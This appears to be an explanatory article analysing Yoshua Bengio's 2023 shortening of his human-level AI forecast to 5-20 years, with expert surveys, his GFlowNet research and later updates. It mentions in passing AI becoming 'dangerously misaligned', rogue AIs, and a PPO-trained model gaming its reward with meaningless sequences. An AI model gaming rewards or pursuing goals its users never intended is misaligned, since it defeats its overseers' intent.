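# Yoshua Bengio's 2023 revision of his human-level AI timeline to 5–20 years

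## What did Bengio predict in 2023, and what had he said before?

In 2023, Yoshua Bengio said, with 90% confidence, that machines would match human intelligence in 5 to 20 years. He had previously thought this was decades or even centuries away. Bengio is a computer scientist at the University of Montreal and one of the founders of deep learning, in which many-layered neural networks learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun. He started Mila, a research institute in Quebec, and later LawZero, a nonprofit that works on safe AI.

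ChatGPT, a chatbot that OpenAI released in November 2022, prompted Bengio to revise his timeline. It runs on a large language model, a neural network trained on huge amounts of text to predict and produce language. In March 2023, OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-4. Both were better than Bengio had expected. Over the rest of the year, he gave several timelines (estimates of when a given level of AI will arrive) in interviews, on his blog and before the US Senate, and these differ more than the usual one-line summary suggests.

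Bengio's 2023 predictions were about two differently defined kinds of AI. In June, *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, published on his blog, used the term "superhuman AI" for a system that outperforms humans on a vast array of tasks. In July, *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023), submitted to a Senate subcommittee, defined human-level AI as systems "comparable to or stronger than humans on most cognitive tasks". Neither definition requires consciousness or a body, and neither includes a test to determine whether a system qualifies.

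Bengio gave the 90% figure in a blog post published on 12 August 2023, *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. He estimated a 90% chance that human-level AI would arrive in 5 to 20 years, or between August 2028 and August 2043. The remaining 10% covers earlier arrival, later arrival, and no arrival at all. He did not say how he divided that 10% or which year he thought most likely.

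Bengio's 90% is a personal judgement, not a statistical confidence interval, which is calculated from data by a fixed procedure that would capture the true value at the stated rate over many repetitions. In the same post, he wrote that researchers can't settle the debate with mathematical models of how research, technology and politics will evolve, and have to fall back on reasoning closer to that of the social sciences.

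### Before 2023

For years, Bengio's answer to the question of when was that nobody could know.

In an interview from about 2016, partly reproduced in the forum post *Yoshua Bengio on AI progress, hype and risks*, Bengio said that computers taking over the world was not his main worry for the foreseeable future. He was more worried about misuse, citing military applications, manipulative advertising and people losing their jobs. The poster took him to believe that advanced AI was far from imminent, but that interpretation doesn't include a date.

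For *Architects of Intelligence* (2018), a book of conversations with 23 prominent figures in AI, the writer Martin Ford asked his interviewees to name the year by which human-level AI would have a 50% chance of existing. Of those who guessed, only two did so on the record: the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who said 2029, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who said 2200. Bengio told Ford, "It's useless to guess a date because we have no clue", and said only that it would not happen in the next few years. Ford let his interviewees revise the edited text, so this was probably a considered answer. When Ford brought up Elon Musk's and Stephen Hawking's warnings about superintelligent machines, Bengio said he considered such scenarios unrealistic and science fiction, though things might be different in a few decades.

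Bengio came closer to giving numbers on 7 June 2019, in *Interview with Yoshua Bengio, Pioneer of AI*, conducted by Toshie Takahashi, a professor at Waseda University in Tokyo. He was sure that people could build machines as intelligent as humans, because the brain is itself a machine, but he didn't know how long it would take. When Takahashi mentioned a DeepMind researcher's guess of 20 or 30 years, Bengio asked how the researcher could know and said, "It could be ten years, it could be 100 years."

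Bengio offered the two numbers to show how little anyone knew, and immediately added that it was impossible to know these things, so they were not a forecast. But the lower number, ten years from June 2019, gives June 2029, which falls inside the range he gave in 2023. He was therefore already willing to consider an early date, at least in conversation.

In early 2022, Bengio objected to forecasting in *Superintelligence*, a post on his blog. He was replying to a 23 January article in the Montreal newspaper *La Presse*, which carried claims that AI could surpass the human brain by 2029 and would be a billion times smarter by mid-century. He wrote that researchers had no consensus on the pace of progress and that "there is also no scientific basis for making such predictions". Research can stall on a problem for a long time or leap ahead after a breakthrough. He thought people should be warier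 of predictions that looked more exact, and he compared naming precise dates to Nostradamus.

In that post, Bengio committed only to qualitative claims. He thought AI at least as smart as people is possible, since human brains already reach that level of intelligence. He thought AI smarter than people is possible too, since machines can have more memory and data and fewer of the biases that evolution left in us. He considered it far from certain that anyone can build AI *wildly* smarter than people, because some computational problems become exponentially harder as they grow. Since nobody knew how fast any of this would come, he wanted governments to start regulating immediately.

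About a year and a half later, his own 90% interval ran from 2028 to 2043, which included the newspaper's 2029. He had objected to people pretending to know, and giving a fifteen-year range claims much less knowledge than giving a single date. But although ChatGPT provided new evidence about AI, it didn't provide a new method of forecasting it, so his 2022 complaint also applies to his own range. Bengio came close to answering this in his August post, where he distinguished between scientists, who should avoid claims they can't support, and decision-makers, who have to take precautions under uncertainty whether or not anyone can support a number. On that view, the range is meant to guide action and doesn't have to be scientific to do so.

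### The estimates of 2023

Bengio wrote about his change of mind before he gave a numerical timeline. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. In April he explained in *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test* that his opinion had changed and that he probably wouldn't have signed a year earlier. In *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, published on 22 May, he judged that AI smarter than humans across the board was closer than most people had expected just a year before. Neither piece included a timeline.

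Bengio's earliest figures are from June 1, 2023, in Democracy Now!'s *Artificial Intelligence “Godfathers” Call for Regulation*. He said he used to think human-level intelligence could take "many more decades, if not centuries", but that it was now possibly just a few years off.

The New Yorker Radio Hour episode *Should We, and Can We, Put the Brakes on Artificial Intelligence?* (2023) is dated the next day, 2 June. In it, Bengio told the host, David Remnick, that most AI researchers had expected something as competent as ChatGPT to take perhaps 10 or 20 years, and human-level intelligence perhaps 50. He said that something smarter than humans "may arrive in as few as five years, I don't know", which gives only the low end of a range.

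Later that month, Mannie (2023), a reporter for Global News, paraphrased him as expecting artificial general intelligence (AGI) in a few years to a few decades. She described AGI as a hypothetical model that could reason through any task a human could.

Bengio gave the 5-to-20-year range twice in the FAQ of 24 June. In one answer he estimated that superhuman intelligence was 5 to 20 years away, and called this a 95% confidence interval. In another he wrote that ChatGPT and GPT-4 had reduced his prediction horizon from 20–100 years to 5–20 years. The lower bound of his old range had become the upper bound of his new one.

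He also showed in the FAQ what he wanted a timeline for. He asked readers to assign probabilities to four statements, all on the assumption that no relevant regulation intervenes:

- A: within 10 years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI at a cost that a midsize company can afford.
- B: given A, someone will deliberately instruct such an AI to do something catastrophic.
- C: given A, someone will instruct it in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its users never intended.
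- D: even if A happens, and then B or C, existing defences will protect us.

He then approximated the risk of catastrophe as P(A) × (1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))) × (1 − P(D)). The middle term is the chance that at least one of B and C happens, if they are independent given A. The timeline affects P(A), the probability of superhuman AI within ten years, and halving P(A) while changing nothing else halves the risk. His 5-to-20-year interval does not determine P(A), because ten years falls inside the interval and he never said how the probability was spread across it.

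A month later, Bengio was more guarded in his testimony to the Senate subcommittee. In the body of the written testimony, he said he had previously placed human-level AI between a few decades and a century away, and now placed it within a few years to a couple of decades. He said Hinton and LeCun shared the new timeframe. He found the short end, "say within 5 years", particularly worrying because governments and scientists would probably need longer than that to prepare. He attached no probability to the range, and the 90% that people sometimes credit to the testimony isn't in it. He was even less precise when he spoke, telling the senators that human-level intelligence "could be within a few years or decades", according to the transcript in Hendrix (2023), in *Transcript*.

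In the August post, Bengio wrote that his earlier estimates for human-level AI needed to change radically: "Instead of decades to centuries, I now see it as 5 to 20 years". This time he gave his confidence as 90%.

Side by side, the four main statements look like this:

| Date (2023) | Where | Old range | New range | Confidence | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 June | The New Yorker Radio Hour | maybe 50 years, for most researchers (human level) | perhaps as few as 5 years | none given | AI smarter than humans |
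| 24 June | Bengio's FAQ | 20 to 100 years | 5 to 20 years | 95% | superhuman AI |
| 25 July | Bengio's written testimony | a few decades to a century | a few years to a couple of decades | none given | human-level AI |
| 12 August | Bengio's August post | decades to centuries | 5 to 20 years | 90% | human-level AI |

### How firm was the old estimate?

The column of old ranges is the least reliable part of the table because every entry is something Bengio said in 2023 about what he, or the field, used to think. When Ford and Takahashi asked him before 2023, he declined to give numbers, and in 2022 he wrote that nobody could seriously do so.

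Bengio's recollections of his earlier estimate also vary. Within about ten weeks, he gave its upper end variously as 50 years, a hundred years, and centuries. In the Senate document alone, he wrote "decades or even centuries" in the summary and a few decades to a century in the main text.

The recollection may still be accurate. Bengio called superintelligence science fiction in 2018, so he plainly didn't expect it soon, and someone can have a strong hunch that something is far away while thinking that any specific date is bogus. He most likely held such a hunch all along and put a range on it only once he had a new range to compare it with. His timeline clearly got shorter, but by how much is uncertain. If his earlier estimate was "20 to 100 years", the change to "5 to 20" divided the lower end by four and the upper end by five. If it was "centuries", the cut was far larger, and if it was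 "it could be ten years, it could be 100", most of the change was at the upper end.

### 90% or 95%, human-level or superhuman?

Bengio gave the new range of 5 to 20 years with 95% confidence in the FAQ, but with 90% confidence in the August post seven weeks later. This doubled the probability he left for arrival outside that range, from 5% to 10%. If he split that probability evenly between earlier and later arrival, the chance of arrival within five years rose from 2.5% to 5%. He didn't explain the change, and it may only reflect rounding.

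Bengio's target also changed, from superhuman AI in June to human-level AI in July. He gave similar ranges for both, though one would expect superhuman AI to come later. Part of the reason is that he thought the gap would be short. In August he endorsed Hinton's argument that machines built on the principles of human intelligence would automatically become superhuman, because computers calculate exactly and share what they learn far faster than people can. The definitions also overlap. An AI that is stronger than humans on most cognitive tasks counts as human-level under the July definition, and would surely count as superhuman under the June one. Bengio seems to have used the terms almost interchangeably that summer. The website Improve the News lists a quotation from the *Economist* of 21 July in which he puts "superhuman AIs" between a few years and a couple of decades away. Four days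 later he gave the Senate the same range for human-level AI.

In September, TIME summarized Bengio and Hinton as separately expecting AI to outperform humans at *all* tasks within 5 to 20 years, a much higher bar than "most cognitive tasks". On 6 December, Bengio (2023) told a Senate forum in *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio* that he, Hinton and LeCun placed AGI between a few years and a few decades away. This time he defined AGI as generalist, autonomous systems that match or surpass people in most or all knowledge work. In a *Guardian* quotation that Improve the News dates to the same day, he applied "five years at least, maybe 20" to a different event, people losing control of AI.

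Anyone checking the forecast therefore has to choose a version first. The August version is the best candidate because it gives a lower and an upper bound and states a confidence level. It can be tested against the definition of human-level AI that Bengio had given the Senate eighteen days earlier.

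## Why did he shorten his estimate?

Bengio shortened his estimate because he came to believe that AI lacked only one major ingredient of human intelligence, deliberate reasoning, and that researchers might supply it soon. His writings from 2023 contain four reasons for this, though he never set out the full argument in one place. Language models had mastered language. GPT-4 reasoned better than ChatGPT, probably just because OpenAI had used more computing power and data. His own group had an approach to the missing reasoning. And companies were spending billions of dollars looking for it.

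He framed this with two terms from psychology. System 1 is fast, intuitive thinking, like recognizing a face, and System 2 is slow, deliberate reasoning, like solving a math problem or planning in detail. In 2019 he told Takahashi that deep learning had made a lot of progress on System 1 but was plainly not enough for higher-level human thinking.

### What ChatGPT and GPT-4 changed

When ChatGPT came out, Bengio first looked for its failures. In odd cases it produced incoherent text, which he took as a sign that it was still far from System 2. Within a month or two, though, its performance convinced him that the best systems had mostly mastered language and were essentially passing the Turing test, which he hadn't expected at all. To pass the test, a machine has to be hard to tell apart from a person in a text chat.

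His 2018 interview in *Architects of Intelligence* helps explain the surprise. He said that a computer that only reads text has trouble getting at what the words mean, and that it needs to connect sentences to images, objects or actions, which he described as long-term research. ChatGPT then got very good at language mainly by reading. So Bengio had been wrong about a specific technical question as well as about the general pace. He still hedged, telling the Senate only that such systems had mastered "at least surface-level language".

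He had also underestimated AI before. In 2018 he listed speech recognition, computer vision, machine translation and the Go-playing program AlphaGo as breakthroughs that researchers hadn't expected. In his testimony, Bengio cited the past decade's surprises as a reason to ask where the field was heading. Repeatedly underestimating progress is a good reason to shorten a forecast, but it can't be the whole explanation, since he knew about most of those surprises in 2018 and still refused to name a date.

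A more specific reason was that GPT-4 was visibly better at System 2 tasks. Bengio thought OpenAI had probably kept the basic design and relied on scaling, which means using more computing power, longer training, and more or better data. He was guessing from outside the company, but if he was right, scaling had produced part of an ability that he thought needed new ideas. In the June FAQ, he concluded that "minor algorithmic changes" might fill the rest of the gap in just a few years.

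Hinton thought that researchers probably already had all the ingredients for human-level AI, while Bengio and LeCun thought that some aspects of reasoning were still missing. Bengio's timeline therefore depended on how hard those would be to find, and he relied on his own research to judge that.

### The approach he thought might supply reasoning

By 2023 Bengio had spent more than two years on a method that he hoped would give neural networks System 2 abilities. He and his PhD student Edward Hu explained the thinking behind it that March in a blog post, *Scaling in the service of reasoning & model-based ML*, which described reasoning as knowledge plus inference. Knowledge is held in a world model, which captures how things work. Inference means searching an enormous space of possible solutions for the few that are probable given the question and the knowledge, which they write as the peaks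 of P(solution | query, knowledge).

Knowledge and inference need different kinds of network. Go has a few simple rules, so a good world model of Go can be tiny, and a compact model is more likely to be right about positions nobody has seen before. But playing Go at champion level takes a very large network, because there are far too many possible continuations to check one by one. Without a lot of data, a network that large overfits, meaning it learns accidental features of its examples and does badly on new ones.

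A large language model uses a single network both to model the world and to make inferences. Bengio and Hu argued that a network big enough to be good at inference can easily end up with an overcomplicated model of the world, and then fail in new situations that people handle without much trouble. For example, a driver who moves to a country where people drive on the other side of the road needs to learn one new rule and can keep everything else they know about driving.

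Bengio and Hu proposed separating the world model from the inference machine. The world model would stay compact. A much larger inference machine would train by answering questions, and the world model would score how well each answer fitted the knowledge stored in it. Real data is scarce, but practice questions are limited only by computing power, so the inference machine could grow very large without overfitting. Bengio and Hu compared this to a scientist who spends two decades in school and can then answer hard questions quickly, without working each one out from scratch.

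They wanted to train the inference machine using generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, which Bengio's group had invented. A GFlowNet learns to propose solutions with probabilities proportional to their scores. If a question has three candidate solutions with scores of 1, 2 and 7, a fully trained GFlowNet proposes them 10%, 20% and 70% of the time. Standard reinforcement learning trains a system to earn as much reward as possible, which would push it toward proposing the top-scoring solution every time.

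When two explanations both fit the facts, a system that keeps only the more likely one will be confidently wrong whenever that explanation is wrong. Keeping the weaker one as well lets the system represent its uncertainty.

A GFlowNet builds each solution in small steps, such as adding one atom at a time to a molecule. In *Generative Flow Networks*, Bengio compared the process to water flowing from a source through branching channels. If the solutions scoring 1 and 2 share a first step and the solution scoring 7 starts differently, three of every ten units of water go down the shared channel and seven go down the other. The network therefore takes the shared step 30% of the time. It then picks the lower-scoring solution one time in three, so it produces the solution scoring 1 10% of the time overall and the solution scoring 2 20% of the time.

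The scores of three solutions are easy to add up, but trillions are too many, so the network has to learn the flows from the solutions it tries. One training rule, called trajectory balance, uses an estimate of the total score, Z, and adjusts the network until Z times the probability of each solution equals that solution's score. The rule takes this simple form when only one sequence of steps leads to each solution, as with text written word by word. In the example, Z is 10 and the best solution has a score of 7. If the network proposes that solution only half the time, Z times its probability is 5, which is below 7, so training makes the solution more likely.

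Two months after Bengio published his 90% interval, his group reported a test on language models. Hu, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Amortizing Intractable Inference in Large Language Models*, taught a model with 6 billion parameters to add and subtract step by step, using a calculator that could handle only two numbers at a time. The training problems had three or four numbers. The researchers compared GFlowNet training with supervised training, which imitates worked examples, and with PPO, a standard reward-maximizing method. The table gives the percentage of new problems that each version solved:

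| Training method | 3 numbers | 4 numbers | 5 numbers (longer than in training) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 72.1 | 19.6 | 12.8 |
| PPO | 30.6 | 13.7 | 5.6 |
| GFlowNet | 95.2 | 75.4 | 40.7 |

PPO did badly partly because the model found meaningless sequences that scored well. The GFlowNet did much better, but this was a toy task with a small model. The experiment also tested only half of the March proposal, since it used an ordinary language model for scoring instead of a separate, compact world model. Hu and colleagues acknowledged that their method improves inference but not the model's knowledge, so it doesn't address hallucination, where a model makes things up.

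Bengio based his argument on other groups' research as well as GFlowNets. In the FAQ, he agreed that AI was still missing fundamental pieces, but pointed out that ChatGPT's success had drawn billions of dollars into the field and that several groups were working on the known weaknesses. He asked what would happen if their research succeeded within a few years.

### Was scaling enough or not?

Bengio's view of scaling seems to have shifted between March and June. In March, Bengio and Hu wrote that further scaling was unlikely to fix language models' factual errors and unpredictable behavior. They cited the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest that had found many well-defined tasks on which larger models did worse. They described separating the world model from the inference machine as a long-term goal. By June, Bengio thought minor changes might be enough and might take only a few years.

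These positions are partly compatible. Scaling can make a model much more capable without making it reliable, and Bengio said in the FAQ that his concern didn't assume that scaling and engineering would be enough. But the FAQ refers readers to the March post for the method, so he was proposing much the same method and expecting it to work sooner.

There is also reason to discount Bengio's optimism about GFlowNets, since they were his own project. When he introduced them on his blog, he wrote, "I have rarely been as enthusiastic about a new research direction". He acknowledged in August 2023 that cognitive biases were probably still affecting his thinking. But the GFlowNet post came before ChatGPT, and his enthusiasm didn't lead him to announce a short timeline then. GFlowNets probably mattered to his estimate only once language models had made System 1 look nearly finished.

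### The hidden mountains

In 2018 and 2019, Bengio had a good argument against believing that the last obstacle to human-level AI was in sight. The argument, which he credited to LeCun, was that researchers are like climbers who see the mountains behind the first one only as they near its top. Bengio told Takahashi that the current obstacles might be the last, or there might be "ten more big challenges" that nobody could see yet.

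The FAQ was written as a dialogue with a skeptic, who raised this same objection and asked why it would be different this time. Bengio replied, "Very true", and said that there might or might not be a major obstacle that nobody had seen, and that it was very difficult to know. Given the stakes, and how badly researchers had failed to foresee recent progress, he recommended "agnostic prudence".

This is a good reason to take precautions, but it doesn't support his numbers. The 95% interval in the same FAQ ends at 20 years, which leaves at most a 5% chance that hidden mountains will delay human-level AI beyond then. It's hard to be that confident while also saying that nobody knows whether the mountains are there.

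Even one major obstacle might delay human-level AI beyond the 20-year upper limit of Bengio's estimate. He told Ford that researchers discovered backpropagation, the procedure for working out how to adjust each part of a network to reduce its errors, in the early 1980s, but didn't succeed in training deep networks with it until around 2006. By his count, that took more than 25 years.

The best argument available to him for a shorter estimate was the growth in investment. Very few groups worked on neural networks around 2000, but by 2023 some of the world's largest companies did. More researchers should solve each problem faster, though they don't reduce the number of problems to be solved.

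### How reasoning improved from 2024 on

Language models did get much better at reasoning soon afterwards, but not through GFlowNets. In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. In a *Financial Times* op-ed, *AI can learn to think before it speaks*, Bengio (2024) reported that o1 scored 83% on AIME, a difficult high school math competition, compared with about 13% for OpenAI's previous model. He called o1's approach a new form of scaling, in which a model spends more time thinking about each answer.

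In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published a method for training a language model to reason. Its researchers gave the model questions with checkable answers and had it write out its reasoning before answering. The model attempted each question several times, simple rules scored each attempt for a correct answer and the right format, and training made the better attempts more likely. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) reported in *DeepSeek-R1* that long chains of reasoning emerged from rewarding outcomes. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project's history, the first version used no human-written examples of reasoning. The final version started from thousands of long chains of thought and added a reward for keeping to one language.

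This is reward-maximizing reinforcement learning, the approach that had done much worse than GFlowNets on the arithmetic task. DeepSeek also kept knowledge and inference in a single network. OpenAI has revealed less about o1, but *GFlowRL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists it with DeepSeek-R1 and Google's Gemini among the systems that rely on reinforcement learning, and describes the dominant methods as reward-maximizing.

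GFlowNets came to this field later, mostly in research papers. *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* (Bartoldson, Venkatraman and colleagues, 2025), which Bengio co-wrote, used the trajectory balance rule to train a model of about a billion parameters on grade-school math. Training ran nearly 50 times faster than with the only reward-maximizing method that reached comparable accuracy. Later that year, *FlowRL* adapted the rule to long chains of reasoning. Liu and colleagues found that FlowRL became unstable on large models. They traced the problem to the small extra network that estimates Z, whose output was so uninformative that replacing it with random noise didn't hurt accuracy. When they instead calculated Z from each group of attempts, they could train models of up to 235 billion parameters. But their programming tests started with models that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's output, so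 much of those models' skill already came from reward-maximizing training.

Reasoning therefore improved quickly, as Bengio had said it could, but at least so far not in the way he expected. A looser version of his idea, also in the FAQ, has proved more accurate. He suggested keeping the existing kind of network and training it with System 2 objectives, on examples that went beyond the observed data. That is a fair description of DeepSeek-R1, which learned from its own scored attempts.

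The speed of progress seems to have surprised Bengio again. In a 2025 talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, he said that the reasoning models of 2024 had overcome barriers that he and others had expected to last many more years. But his slides *The future of AI*, for a September 2025 conference, still listed reasoning among the main gaps to AGI, noting "some incoherences" alongside outstanding progress over the previous year.

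### Why human-level AI might not stay human-level

Like Hinton, Bengio thought that human-level AI would quickly become superhuman. He argued in his May 2023 post on rogue AIs that a computer with human-level *learning* abilities would generally surpass people, because digital systems can copy themselves and pool what the copies learn. One copy can learn medicine while another learns law, and each can then acquire what the other learned.

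People can share knowledge only slowly. In August, Bengio put the speed of spoken language at 39 bits per second. At that rate, a person would need about 13,000 years to say aloud a trillion parameters stored at 16 bits each. Connected computers can also read many sources at once. Bengio told the Senate that ChatGPT had absorbed in a few months text that would take tens of thousands of human lifetimes to read. Programs also don't age as brains do.

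However, ChatGPT already had these advantages and wasn't at human level. They multiply a system's ability to learn, which may be weak. Bengio acknowledged in the rogue AI post that evolution has given human brains useful built-in assumptions that AI systems lack. His Senate definition of human-level AI is based on performance on cognitive tasks and doesn't mention learning. An AI could meet it after a huge amount of training and still learn new things less efficiently than a person does, in which case the step from human-level to superhuman might take longer than he expected.

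Bengio (2024) later gave another reason to expect a short gap between AGI and superintelligence, in *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security*. If an AI were as good at AI research as the best few people in a leading lab, the computers that had trained it could run the equivalent of hundreds of thousands of automated workers, all improving AI. Some experts, he wrote, thought the transition could then take anywhere from a few months to a few years.

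## How well does the 5-to-20-year range hold up?

Nothing has contradicted Bengio's range so far, but it has barely been tested. Counted from his August 2023 post, the range begins in August 2028. Until then, people can only judge whether AI is on course to reach human level within it.

### What the range commits him to

Bengio gave two endpoints and a confidence level, but no median and no shape, so anything more precise needs extra assumptions. Suppose he put 5% before August 2028 and 5% after August 2043, and suppose the waiting time is log-normal, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. The median is then √(5 × 20) = 10 years, or August 2033. The standard deviation of the logarithm is ln(2) / 1.645, or about 0.42, because 5% of a bell curve lies more than 1.645 standard deviations below the middle. These figures give a probability for any date:

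| Date | Years since the forecast | Chance that human-level AI has arrived |
|---|---|---|
| 5 December 2026 | 3.3 | 0.4% |
| End of 2027 | 4.4 | 2.5% |
| August 2028 | 5 | 5% |
| End of 2030 | 7.4 | 24% |
| August 2033 | 10 | 50% |
| August 2043 | 20 | 95% |

The median depends on how we assume the probability is distributed. Spreading the 90% evenly over the fifteen years would move the median to early 2036. Under any distribution, Bengio left at most 10% for arrival before August 2028, so his forecast implied at least a 90% chance that human-level AI would not exist by December 2026. His old range made that close to certain. We therefore learn almost nothing from its absence about which range was better.

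The size of the revision is a bigger problem. In the June FAQ, Bengio gave 95% confidence for the new range but no confidence level for the old one. The old range began at 20 years, where the new one ends. If he was also 95% confident in the old range, his probability of superhuman AI within 20 years rose from 2.5% to 97.5%, which moved the odds from 1:39 to 39:1, a factor of about 1,500. To justify that change under Bayes' rule, what he saw that winter would have to be about 1,500 times more likely if superhuman AI was less than 20 years away than if it was further off.

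Two language models are unlikely to have been informative enough to justify so large a revision. More likely, Bengio was too confident in the old range or is too confident in the new one. In 2019 he said human-level AI could be ten years away or a hundred, which suggests that he never held the old range very firmly. If so, his views changed less than the two ranges imply.

### What others forecast in 2023

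In an interview carried by Technology Times, Geoffrey Hinton also put the crunch at 5 to 20 years away, but said he wouldn't rule out a year or two, or 100 years. Bengio told TIME that he and Hinton had reached very similar conclusions without talking to each other.

They also had different reasons. Bengio thought researchers might soon supply the reasoning that AI lacked, whereas Hinton had come to think that digital intelligence is probably much better than biological intelligence. Analytics India Magazine quotes Hinton saying that GPT-4 has thousands of times more knowledge in about 2% of the weights, the adjustable connections in a network. Still, they were old colleagues reacting to the same few products, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent forecasters.

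In his Senate testimony, Bengio said Yann LeCun shared the new estimate. But six weeks earlier, at a press event in Paris, LeCun had said there was "no question" that machines would eventually outsmart people, though not for many years (Taylor, 2023, *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*). Verdict described his timeline as years or perhaps even decades.

LeCun's earlier estimate just about fits inside Bengio's range, but only near the top, and his statements don't support the lower end. He has continued to expect slow progress. Fortune (2026) quoted him saying at Davos in January 2026 that training on text alone would never produce human-level intelligence. His new company is trying to build models of the physical world from video instead. In May he told Axios, in *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026), that current tools were "still not very good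 at reasoning" and wouldn't reach human level "for quite a while".

For the wider field, the best evidence is a pair of surveys by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, one conducted before ChatGPT's release and one after. The *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (AI Impacts, 2022) ran from June to August 2022 and drew about 740 responses from recent authors at two major machine learning conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the second survey, which covered 2,778 researchers from six publication venues in the fall of 2023.

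The researchers asked about two targets. High-level machine intelligence means that unaided machines can do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Full automation of labor means that machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. In both cases, respondents were told to consider whether it would be feasible, ignoring whether anyone would adopt it. These are the years by which the combined forecasts gave a 50% chance, with the results of an earlier survey from 2016:

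| Survey | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The field moved in the same direction as Bengio, but much less. Its forecast date for AI that can do every task shifted by one year between 2016 and 2022, then moved 13 years earlier over the next year, which included the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The new date, 2047, was still 14 years later than the 2033 median inferred for Bengio. Part of that gap comes from the definitions, since "every task" is a much higher bar than Bengio's "most cognitive tasks" and includes physical work.

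At the early end, though, the researchers thought rapid progress was more likely than he did. They gave a 10% chance that machines would beat people at every task by 2027, while Bengio gave at most a 10% chance of reaching an easier target by August 2028. He differed from them mainly in his confidence that human-level AI wouldn't take much longer than 20 years. A combined forecast is bound to be wide because it averages the distributions of people who disagree, but their disagreement is also a reason for each of them to be wary of a narrow range.

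### Why wording moves the answers by decades

The 2023 survey's dates for when machines could do every task and every occupation are about 70 years apart. This is odd because occupations are made of tasks, so machines that can do every task can presumably do every occupation. Grace and colleagues don't know why the dates differ, but they offer possible explanations. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about all occupations, people had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name a job likely to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about a particular job, such as a surgeon's, may make full automation seem further off. Some respondents may also have thought about physical work only when the question mentioned occupations, or about when employers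 would actually replace people, despite the instructions.

Even with the same target, the question's format changed the answers a lot. Half the respondents got probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and supplied the number of years for each. The other half got numbers of years, usually 10, 20 and 50, and supplied the probabilities. For machines that can do every task, the 50% point was 17 years away in the first group and 34 in the second. Nobody knows which format is more accurate, so the researchers averaged them. Bengio's statement resembles the first format because he chose a probability and gave years to match. Seventeen years would be 2040, which is inside his range.

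The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, suggests that most people have no settled view on such questions and make one up when asked, so small changes in wording can affect their answers. Many of the respondents had spent their careers on subjects like computer vision or robot arms and may never have considered when machines would do everything. He also cites Platt's law, the observation that people tend to predict transformative AI about 30 years from whenever they make the forecast. A 30-year forecast sounds neither naive nor defeatist, and the forecaster will probably have retired before it can be tested.

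The 2023 survey has a sign of this too. Between 2022 and 2023, the dates for 32 specific tasks moved only one year earlier on average, while the date for AI being able to do *every* task moved 13 years earlier. If people based their overall forecasts on beliefs about particular abilities, those numbers would probably have moved more closely together. Bengio had thought much harder about the question than a typical respondent, but he changed his target and confidence level that summer, which looks like a milder case of the same problem.

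Experts have also been overconfident about narrower questions. Alexander checked the 2022 respondents' forecasts for those 32 tasks against events up to early 2023. AI could already do nine of them, all earlier than the median forecast, and the experts had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of being done so early. ChatGPT, released three months after the survey, accounted for five of the nine. The experts had expected those five to take between four and ten years.

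This result should be read with some caution, because so soon after the survey we can only observe tasks that were done early, and several had already been done when it went out. Still, if the experts had been well calibrated, only about three of the 32 tasks should ever have been done before the dates by which the experts gave them a 10% chance. This doesn't prove that Bengio's range is too narrow, but it suggests that an AI expert's 90% confidence may deserve less than 90% belief, and that in this case the tasks that surprised the experts were done earlier than expected.

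### What Bengio has said since

Since 2023, Bengio has mostly talked about timing conditionally. In a CNBC interview that Futurism reported, he said, "If it's five years, we're not ready". In October 2025, according to Fortune (2025), he said that major risks from AI could start appearing in five to ten years and that people should prepare in case they came sooner. That forecast is about danger, not human-level AI, and Bengio thinks an AI can be dangerous well before it matches people at everything.

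He came closest to updating his forecast in a January 2026 interview at Davos, summarized in Business Today's *Human-Level AI In Just 5 Years?* (2026). At the fast end of the spectrum he described, AI could do most of what people do by January 2031, about seven and a half years after his original forecast. At the slow end, which has no date, obstacles that nobody has found yet (the hidden mountains mentioned earlier) hold back progress.

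The same month, he told the podcast host Marina Mogilko that he was "fairly agnostic about timelines" because the speed of science is hard to predict. According to the transcript in The Singju Post (2026), he preferred to look at measured trends and cited one from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems on software tasks. METR rates each task by how long it takes a human engineer, then finds the longest tasks that AI can complete. Bengio said that this length was doubling every seven months, that AI could then plan about half an hour ahead, and that it would reach human level in about five years if the trend continued. He added that progress might slow, or speed up if AI began to help with AI research.

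Bengio didn't say how long a task AI must be able to handle to count as human level. Over five years, task length would double about 8.6 times, growing from half an hour to 190 hours, or nearly five working weeks. His five-year figure therefore corresponds to AI that can handle a software project of about a month.

AI has since improved faster than Bengio's figures implied. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives METR's measurement, published on 8 May 2026, for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The model could complete tasks of 3 hours and 6 minutes with 80% success. Starting from half an hour in January 2026 and doubling every seven months, AI should have reached that level in about July 2027. Applying the same doubling time from the Mythos result moves the 190-hour mark from early 2031 to the autumn of 2029. This estimate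 is rough, since Bengio didn't say which success rate his half hour referred to and one model can be an outlier. AI is also unusually well suited to software tasks. Even so, the new date falls near the start of his 5-to-20-year range.

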